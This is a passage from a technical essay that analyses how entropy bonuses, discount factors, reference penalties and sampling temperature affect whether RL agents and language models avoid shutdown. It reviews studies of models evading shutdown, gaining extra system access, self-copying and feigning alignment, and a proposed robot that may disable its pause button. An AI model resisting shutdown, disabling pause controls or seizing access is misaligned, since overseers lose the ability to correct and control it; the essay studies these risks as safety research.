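Comparing discount factors at a fixed temperature can be misleading, because many training programs adjust the temperature automatically. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the algorithm raises the temperature when the agent's choices are less random than the target and lowers it when they are more random.

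Suppose a designer applies this method to the running state of the shutdown example, with a target entropy of 1.0 and a maximum of ln 5, or 1.61. Only one probability of shutdown, about 0.71, gives the target entropy, so the algorithm has to reach that probability at every γ. It does this by lowering the temperature from 2.0 at γ = 0.5 to 0.39 at γ = 0.9 and 0.038 at γ = 0.99, which cancels the effect of far-sightedness on survival.

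Zhan and colleagues consider this method short-sighted because it accounts for only one step at a time. They instead set a budget for the discounted entropy of the whole trajectory, equal to a scaled per-step target divided by 1−γ. This led to higher returns in simulated robot tasks. On a simulated humanoid, for example, the average final return was 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm they extended.

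In the shutdown example, however, the change of method would make the agent much more likely to stay on:

| Discount factor γ | Chance of shutdown per step, with a per-step target of 1.0 | Chance of shutdown per step, with a trajectory budget of 1.0/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.004 |

An agent produces no more entropy after it shuts down, so it can meet an entropy budget for the whole trajectory only by running for longer. The robot experiments don't test this prediction directly because their default entropy targets are negative, which is possible with continuous actions. A negative budget doesn't require the agent to keep running in the same way.

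### How much reward the agent gives up

An entropy-regularised agent that stays on in the shutdown example gives up reward, because it receives the payment later or not at all. The earlier limit on a step-level agent's losses also holds for this agent in any environment, as Pitis notes. With at most m actions in each state, its expected return falls short of the optimal return by at most

α ln m/(1−γ)

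This is because the optimal policy can't score higher than the agent's own policy on reward plus bonus, and the agent's bonuses are at most α ln m per step.

At a temperature of 0.1, the bound compares with the actual losses in the shutdown example as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Upper bound on loss | Actual loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | < 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 10.0 |

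With temperature and the payment fixed, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the agent from losing almost nothing to losing almost everything. At low γ, the bound greatly overestimates the loss. At γ = 0.99, it exceeds the whole payment, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) explains why the losses can be so much smaller than the bound. It studies agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. Let Δ be the smallest loss in Q* from taking a suboptimal action. As the temperature α falls toward zero, the agent's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−Δ/α), much faster than α itself. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same exponential rate, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

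In the shutdown example, Δ is the loss from waiting one step, D(1−γ). The agent there receives an ordinary entropy bonus, but the same rate applies, because at low temperatures its probability of continuing is about k exp(−Δ/α). At γ = 0.9, Δ is 1, ten times the temperature used in the table. At γ = 0.99, Δ is 0.1, equal to the temperature, and the exponential decline has not yet begun. Behaviour is therefore near-optimal only if the temperature is well below the loss from the smallest mistake, and far-sightedness can make some of these losses very small.

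The guarantee also weakens as γ rises because the upper bound includes a power of 1/α whose exponent can grow with γ. With five actions and a uniform reference policy, the exponent can be as high as 161 at γ = 0.99, so the bound may be useless until the temperature is extremely low.

#### Temperature as training time

Müller and Cayci also find a link between temperature and the length of training. They consider an idealised version of natural policy gradient, a method that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that do better than the agent's average. The agent has a finite number of states, updates its policy continuously and knows its exact values. After training for time t on reward alone, its policy is the same as the optimal policy at temperature 1/t with a penalty for departing from its initial policy. An agent that stops training early therefore behaves as if it had a high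 temperature, even without an entropy bonus.

We can check this in the shutdown example. If the agent starts by choosing evenly among its five actions, it shuts down with probability 0.2 per step. Training raises this probability at every γ, but more slowly when γ is higher. The probability reaches 1/2 after 0.19 units of training time at γ = 0.5, 0.56 at γ = 0.9 and 4.8 at γ = 0.99. This agent never becomes as reluctant to shut down as one with an ordinary entropy bonus, because a penalty for departing from a uniform policy does not reward having more actions.

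### The limit as γ approaches 1

As γ approaches 1, researchers often replace the discounted total with the long-run average per step, as Grytskyy and colleagues do:

average reward + α × average entropy of the action choices

*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) uses this objective. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use a more general form, with a reference policy, in *EVAL*. In a small gridworld, they found that a discounted agent's return approached that of an average-reward agent as γ rose. They argue that the discounted agent's planning horizon has to be longer than the mixing time, roughly how long its behaviour takes to settle into a long-run pattern. This time is hard to estimate in practice, so designers often choose a γ that seems high enough.

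The performance of soft actor-critic can depend heavily on the discount factor γ. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that the algorithm struggles to control a simulated swimming robot at the common default of γ = 0.99. It could solve the task after careful tuning of γ, but the result remained sensitive to the exact value.

Both algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes the best long-run average the same wherever the agent starts. An irreversible shutdown breaks this assumption, but the shutdown example is simple enough to solve anyway.

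The approach in *EVAL* calculates the long-run average from a matrix. For a deterministic environment with an ordinary entropy bonus, we can make the entry for each pair of states the sum of exp(reward/α) over all actions that lead from one to the other. Write w for the reward per step after shutdown. The matrix is then:

| From | To running | To shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Running | k | exp(D/α) |
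| Shut down | 0 | exp(w/α) |

The long-run average is α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast the matrix's entries grow when it is repeatedly multiplied by itself. Because one off-diagonal entry is zero, the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries, k and exp(w/α). A running agent can therefore achieve a long-run average of α ln k by staying on or w by shutting down. The reward D does not affect either average because the agent receives it only once.

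If w = 0, the agent never shuts down at any temperature above zero, however large D is. This agrees with the discounted formula, where α* falls to zero as γ approaches 1. But the result depends on the order of the limits. The agent shuts down at once for every γ below 1 if the temperature falls to zero first, but never shuts down if γ approaches 1 first. To predict what a nearly optimal and very far-sighted agent does here, we therefore also need to know how α compares with D(1−γ).

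If w = 1, the average-reward agent shuts down at temperatures below 1/ln k (0.72 when k = 4) and stays on at higher temperatures. For the discounted agent with k = 4, the temperature at which shutdown and continuing are equally likely at each step approaches 0.48 as γ approaches 1. This temperature is lower because it describes a single step, while the long-run average depends only on where the agent ends up. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, the discounted agent's chance of shutdown approaches 0.24 per step, so it will probably continue at any given step but will almost certainly shut down eventually.

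#### A penalty for each step instead of a discount

The step penalty of Rahme and Adams gives a different answer again. As before, each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by c, and rewards don't lose value with delay. Write Z for the total weight of all trajectories from the running state that end in shutdown. Then

Z = c[kZ + exp(D/α)]

The chance of shutting down is the share of Z that comes from trajectories that stop immediately, which is 1 − ck. Neither the payment nor the temperature affects it, because the agent receives the full payment whenever it stops. Rahme and Adams's condition requires c to be below 1/(k+1) here, so the agent shuts down with probability above 1/(k+1) at each step, or more than one in five with four continuing actions. The extreme reluctance to shut down at high temperatures therefore depends on the form of discounting.

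### When some actions amplify the future

So far γ has been the same for every action and always below 1. Pitis also considers actions with their own discount factors, some of them above 1. Such an action makes later rewards count for more, as a good investment might. In his example, an agent in a single state can choose between a safe action, with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action, with a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2.

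An optimal agent always chooses the safe action, which is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 in total. But an entropy-regularised agent gives every action some probability, and Pitis proves that its soft Bellman equation has no finite solution if its inverse temperature is below

β₀ = (1/5) ln(27/4) ≈ 0.382

This threshold follows from the softmax rule. At a soft value V, the safe action has probability P = exp(β(10 − V/2)) and the risky action has probability Q = exp(β(V − 25)). A solution requires P + Q = 1, and under that constraint P²Q is at most 4/27, reached when P = 2/3 and Q = 1/3. Since P²Q equals exp(−5β) for every V, a solution exists only if exp(−5β) is at most 4/27, which means β is at least β₀.

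At the threshold, the agent takes the risky action one time in three, so its average discount factor is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. If it acted more randomly, the future would on average gain weight with each step. An entropy-regularised agent could therefore place unlimited value on staying active in an environment where an optimal agent would not.

The threshold of 0.382 applies only to this example and this reward scale. If all the rewards were ten times larger, it would be 0.0382. According to Pitis, there is no threshold if the far future eventually stops mattering under every policy, including bad ones. The example violates this condition because, if the agent always takes the risky action, each step counts twice as much as the one before. With a single γ below 1 for all actions, the condition always holds, and the soft Bellman equation has a finite solution at every temperature.

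The following table shows how the chance of shutdown at the first step changes in the shutdown example, given an ordinary discount factor and at least two continuing actions.

| Agent | As temperature rises | As γ approaches 1, single payment | As γ approaches 1, payment at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No temperature | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Outcome-level softmax over plans of limited length | Falls towards 1 divided by the number of plans | Falls, because later shutdown is worth almost as much | Rises towards a fixed value |
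| Step-level softmax | Falls towards 1/(k+1) | Falls towards 1/(k+1) | Does not change |
| Entropy-regularised | Falls towards roughly k^(−1/(1−γ)) | Falls towards 0 at any positive temperature | Falls to 1 − k exp(−1/α), or to 0 if α is at least 1/ln k |

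## What do the results say about AI systems trained today?

The theorems begin with a goal and derive a choice. An engineer begins with a reward signal and ends up with a large set of learned parameters. To get from the theorems to a prediction about the trained system, we need four further claims:

- Training gives the system a goal, or something that works like one.
- Most of the goals that training could plausibly produce favour keeping options open.
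- The system's way of choosing lets this tendency show in its behaviour.
- In use, the system faces choices where one branch offers more outcomes that matter to its goal.

The fourth claim depends on how we divide up outcomes, as the Dreamland problem and the sales chatbot showed. The other three depend on how engineers train and run these systems.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner now rejects the view behind his first theorems, that an agent trained on a reward function learns to choose whatever earns the most reward. He compares a reward signal to a learning rate for each piece of experience, because it sets how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the behaviour. The agent may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied reward during training. For example, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys,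 collected keys and ignored the chests.

Turner therefore thinks the results about optimal policies are misleading and of little practical use in AI alignment. He has added disclaimers to the 2021 paper. He still thinks the mathematics is informative about an agent that plans with an internal utility function, for example by comparing how many diamonds each plan would produce. We cannot learn from the theorems whether a trained model contains such a function.

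Some researchers argue that certain training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, so designers should know what the optimum looks like. This is a good reason to distrust a design that is unsafe at the optimum. But the proofs generally require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible for a large model. Turner and Tadepalli also say that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

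Turner has more confidence in the later theorem because it can apply to the training process, as in the *Montezuma's Revenge* example. That process may be retargetable even if the trained system doesn't optimize for reward.

However, designers don't choose reward functions at random. Suppose an agent can quit at any of a million steps, and each possible reward function rewards quitting at only one of them. Under 999,564 of these functions, the agent should continue past step 436. A designer who wants it to quit at step 436 can reward that, and the theorem doesn't imply that the training will be any harder.

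Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal consistent with its training rewards. Those rewards don't determine the values that the goal assigns to situations absent from training, and the shutdown result comes from permuting only those values. This is closer to real training, since no training set covers every situation. But the undetermined values need not be arbitrary. For example, a model that has learned to follow instructions might treat an unfamiliar instruction to stop much like the familiar ones.

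### A penalty for departing from a reference model

The third claim is about the choice rule, where language models differ from the agents discussed so far. After learning to predict text, a model is usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses and each one is scored. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a simple version, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

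The designer usually subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), this is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of training. If we treat each whole response as one action, the objective is

average reward − α × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀)

The solution is the reference-weighted softmax rule from Pitis, which is also the form used in reinforcement learning from human feedback:

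π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(βQ(a)), where β = 1/α

The penalty strength α again acts as a temperature. As α falls towards zero, the model puts all its probability on the best of the responses that π₀ could produce. As α grows, the model approaches π₀, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus approaches a uniform choice.

Text generation also meets two conditions required for step-by-step choice to be equivalent to softmax over trajectories: adding a word to a text has a deterministic result, and training often gives one undiscounted reward at the end of a finite response. A model that maximizes the objective exactly therefore samples whole responses with probability proportional to π₀ × exp(reward/α). If the model uses tools or talks to people, its environment is no longer deterministic and the exact equivalence fails.

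#### Habits instead of counts

The theorem for outcome-level softmax relies on the condition that swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities. The factor π₀ breaks this condition because each outcome keeps its own reference probability.

The Pac-Man game shows how much this matters. Suppose the reference policy ends in death 98 per cent of the time and reaches each fruit 1 per cent of the time. The three endings are again assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in each of the six possible orders. The table gives the number of orders for which survival is more likely than death.

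| Temperature α | Ordinary softmax | Softmax weighted by the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 20 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At high temperatures, the agent weighted by the reference policy dies because that policy usually leads to death, even though the agent survives in two of the three endings. If the reference policy usually led to survival, a strong penalty would make the agent usually survive too.

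A reference policy can also correct for duplicate responses, such as paraphrases. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) splits the penalty for departing from the reference policy into two parts, one for changing how often each class of response occurs and one for changing the mix within a class. If reward depends only on the class, the best policy keeps the reference policy's mix within each class. The number of paraphrases in a class then doesn't affect how often the class occurs, provided its total reference probability stays the same.

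But some training programs add an entropy bonus as well, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* describes this as standard. Suppose the bonus has strength δ and applies to the entropy of the whole response. The solution becomes

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(α/(α+δ)) × exp(reward/(α+δ))

If we split a response into n equally likely versions, their combined weight grows by a factor of n^(δ/(α+δ)). For 100 versions, this factor is 10 if the bonus and penalty are equally strong, and about 1.5 if the bonus is a tenth as strong as the penalty. Real programs may calculate the entropy one word at a time and ignore how each word affects later entropy. Training then pushes the model less towards places with many choices, as with the modified algorithm that Yu and colleagues tested.

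#### How strongly the penalty holds

As with any softmax temperature, the penalty strength matters only relative to the scale of the rewards. Suppose the reference model resists shutdown 1 per cent of the time, and resisting earns one more point than complying. The optimal policy then resists this often:

| Penalty strength α | Change in the odds of resisting | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|---|
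| 10 | × 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | × 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.005 | × 10⁸⁶ or more | > 99.9% |

These penalty strengths are realistic. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses 10, 1 and 0.1, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares 0.005 with no penalty, though their reward scales may differ from the one here. A weak penalty does little to prevent behaviour that earns reward, even if the reference model rarely behaves that way. Enough reward can make any option likely unless the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero.

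However, training that rewards correctness usually doesn't directly reward resisting shutdown. All correct responses earn the same reward, so they have the same relative frequencies under the optimal policy as in the reference model. A behaviour becomes more common only if it helps the model succeed.

Suppose 2 per cent of the reference model's responses include an attempt to gain extra access to a computer system. If these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and other responses succeed 50 per cent of the time, their share rises only to 2.4 per cent, even when the penalty is close to zero. If they always succeed and other responses succeed one time in 100, their share rises to 67 per cent. Tasks that are very hard to complete honestly are therefore a greater concern than tasks where gaining access helps only a little.

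Some training methods also update the reference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* considers training in rounds, where each round's result becomes the next round's reference. If the rewards stay the same, the formula gives π₀ × exp(m × reward/α) after m rounds, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

#### When training does not reach the formula

These figures all describe an exact optimum, which real training may not reach. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses a model that can answer or abstain and loses reward for wrong answers. If the model answers with probability p, the penalty for departing from the reference pulls it back with a force proportional to p(1−p). The reward signal has a corresponding factor, and both factors approach zero as p does. The model drifts towards never answering and can stay near that point for a very long time.

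Other settings also change the model's randomness. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that models trained on automatically checked answers often become nearly deterministic. Part of the cause is clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. Limiting updates against poor responses raises entropy, while limiting updates in favour of good ones lowers it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports that a penalty of 0.005 slowed the loss of entropy in models of two sizes. The penalty strength set for training is therefore a poor guide to how random the finished model is.

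### Sampling temperature is a different quantity

Users of language models often encounter temperature as a setting they can change without retraining. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the usual formula, a softmax with logits in place of utilities and a sampling temperature T.

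The sampling temperature T doesn't change what the model learned. Raising the penalty strength in training moves the model towards the reference model π₀, while raising T moves it towards random tokens. Suppose a model complies with shutdown 99 per cent of the time and resists 1 per cent of the time, and a single token decides which. At T = 2 it resists 9 per cent of the time, and at T = 0.5 it resists 0.01 per cent. Retraining with a very strong penalty would instead make it resist about as often as the reference model does.

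Sampling also happens one token at a time, so a high T causes errors that can compound, much as they do for a step-level softmax agent. But the logits reflect patterns learned from text prediction and any changes from reinforcement learning, and are not estimates of long-term value.

Models differ in how much temperature affects them. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. One small model's success rate fell from 54 to 42 per cent, while the rates of two newer models hardly changed. In a market-research simulation, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that responses became erratic and nonsensical at temperatures above 1.8.

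### What have experiments on language models measured?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to vary a language model's entropy bonus, reference penalty, temperature or discount factor and measure the effect on shutdown avoidance or resource-gathering. Several studies measure related behaviour but vary other factors.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, come closest. They followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training, first on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They tested 16 saved versions on the same 76 prompts, which cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. Another language model scored each response, and the table gives the share it judged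 to show the behaviour.

| Stage of training | Share of responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example responses | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started producing it. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. More reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase the behaviour. This counts against a simple prediction that optimising a model for reward makes it seek power.

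But the measurements are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of responses at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The average score fell less sharply than the share in the table, from 0.30 to 0.22. The 1,024-token limit on responses may also have cut off some of the model's reasoning, so changes in the length of that reasoning could have affected the scores.

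Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a penalty for diverging from a reference model, together with narrow rewards for correct answers, may limit power-seeking. They did not vary either one, so their experiment can't test this. They also always took the most likely next token, so they could not measure how often the model would show the behaviour when sampling at random. They prompted the model to say what it would do, but did not give it lasting control over anything.

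In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models tasks in a computer terminal and checked what they did. Across 1,680 runs, they varied factors such as monitoring, the stakes, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest route was available. These factors describe the situation, and none is a training setting. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for logically inconsistent decisions that favour the model's own survival, and notes that the theories behind such tests mainly concern reinforcement learning agents.

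The best-known reports of resistance to shutdown come from tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews these tests and notes that their settings were adversarial. The tests show that current models can resist shutdown under pressure, but they don't show whether the training temperature or horizon contributes.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) measured the threshold at which language-model agents halted under a protocol in their instructions, and found nearly the same threshold at four sampling temperatures. This suggests that clear instructions can matter more than sampling noise, but the agents were following a rule about when to stop, and the test gave them no reason to resist.

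To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with different reference penalties, entropy bonuses and episode lengths. They could then tell each copy to stop, give it chances to continue, and sample many responses at several temperatures. If the formula above holds, a stronger reference penalty should move the rate of resistance closer to the reference model's rate, whether up or down. An entropy bonus should raise the rate mainly where continuing offers more choices than stopping.

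### Could randomness or a short horizon make a system safer?

High temperatures and low discount factors weakened some of the tendencies in earlier examples, but a higher temperature made the entropy-regularised agent in the shutdown example more reluctant to stop, so raising the temperature is not a reliable safeguard. A strong reference penalty is only as safe as the reference model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* points out that such a penalty forces a trade-off between return and the probability of bad outputs, so it can also limit safety training.

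Raising the sampling temperature can also undo safe behaviour that training has produced. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) retested models on harmful requests that they had refused when always choosing the most likely token. At a temperature of 2, all the models lost some of these refusals, and in the worst case only 84 per cent remained.

Short episodes look more promising, because a model whose episode ends after one response earns nothing for surviving beyond it. However, this limits only which rewards can influence training. The model may still have learned from human-written text to reason about distant consequences, and it can do that reasoning within a single response. Designers who want a system to complete long tasks also have a reason to reward it over longer periods.

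#### Softly maximising human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) makes randomness part of a safety proposal. Its robot tries to increase people's power instead of its own, without guessing what anyone currently wants. A person's power depends on how reliably they could reach each of many possible goals. Power is measured in bits, so someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits. The combined measure gives the most weight to the people with the least power.

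The robot maximises this measure only softly because Heitzig and Potham expect any measure to miss some important aspect of power, and full maximisation could push that aspect to an extreme. Each action has an expected future penalty, which is higher when people have less power. The robot chooses actions with probability proportional to penalty^(−β_r), rather than by ordinary softmax. At β_r = 5, the value in their experiment, an action with half the penalty of another is 32 times as likely, and one with a 10 per cent lower penalty is 1.7 times as likely.

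Under this rule, multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the designer doesn't have to match β_r to an arbitrary scale. For the same reason, a delay that reduces every goal's chance of success by the same factor doesn't make the robot's choices more random.

The robot also allows for people's mistakes. If a person chooses by softmax with inverse temperature β_h, the robot offers them about (exp(β_h) − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, that is about 19 options at β_h = 3 and about 2 at β_h = 1. An entropy bonus would keep growing with the number of options, even if the person could no longer choose well among them.

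In a small gridworld, a person could not pass a locked door. With γ = 0.99, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so the objective can produce helpful behaviour. The experiment had no pause button and did not compare different values of β_r or γ.

#### Would the robot accept a pause button?

The follow-up by Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyses this question mathematically. A working pause button gives the person one more bit of power, but using it takes away the robot's help. Let d be the number of bits the robot's help adds, and p the probability that the person has the robot paused at any step. When the person has a lot of power to begin with, the robot keeps the button working if approximately

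pγd < 1

With d = 10, the robot accepts the button if p is below about 0.2 when γ = 0.5, or below about 0.1 when γ = 0.99. A more short-sighted robot is more willing to be paused because it gives less weight to the help it couldn't give later. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, since the person would then lose its help permanently.

The threshold depends heavily on how the robot scores power. The proof raises the number of bits to a power, while the definition in the main text raises 2 to a power proportional to the number of bits. If we use the definition, with a cost of 2^(−bits), the condition becomes

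(1 − γp)/2 + γp × 2^(d−1) < 1

With d = 10 and γ = 0.99, the robot now disables the button if p is above about 0.001. It would therefore disable the button if a person wanted to pause it one time in 100.

The proof also assumes that the robot always takes the best action, so it doesn't describe soft maximisation. To estimate the effect of softness, we can compare the costs of keeping the button on and keeping it off, and apply β_r = 5 to a single choice between them. If p is close to zero, the robot keeps the button on about 32 times out of 33. If p is 0.01, keeping the button on has about 5.6 times the cost of keeping it off, and the robot does so only about once in 5,300 choices. At this setting, randomness hardly makes the robot more likely to keep the button on when its objective favours keeping it off.

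Heitzig and Potham list "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among the possible effects of their design. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when refusing increased human power according to its measure. But they chose soft maximisation because the measure might be wrong, and if it is wrong, people would most need to be able to pause the robot.
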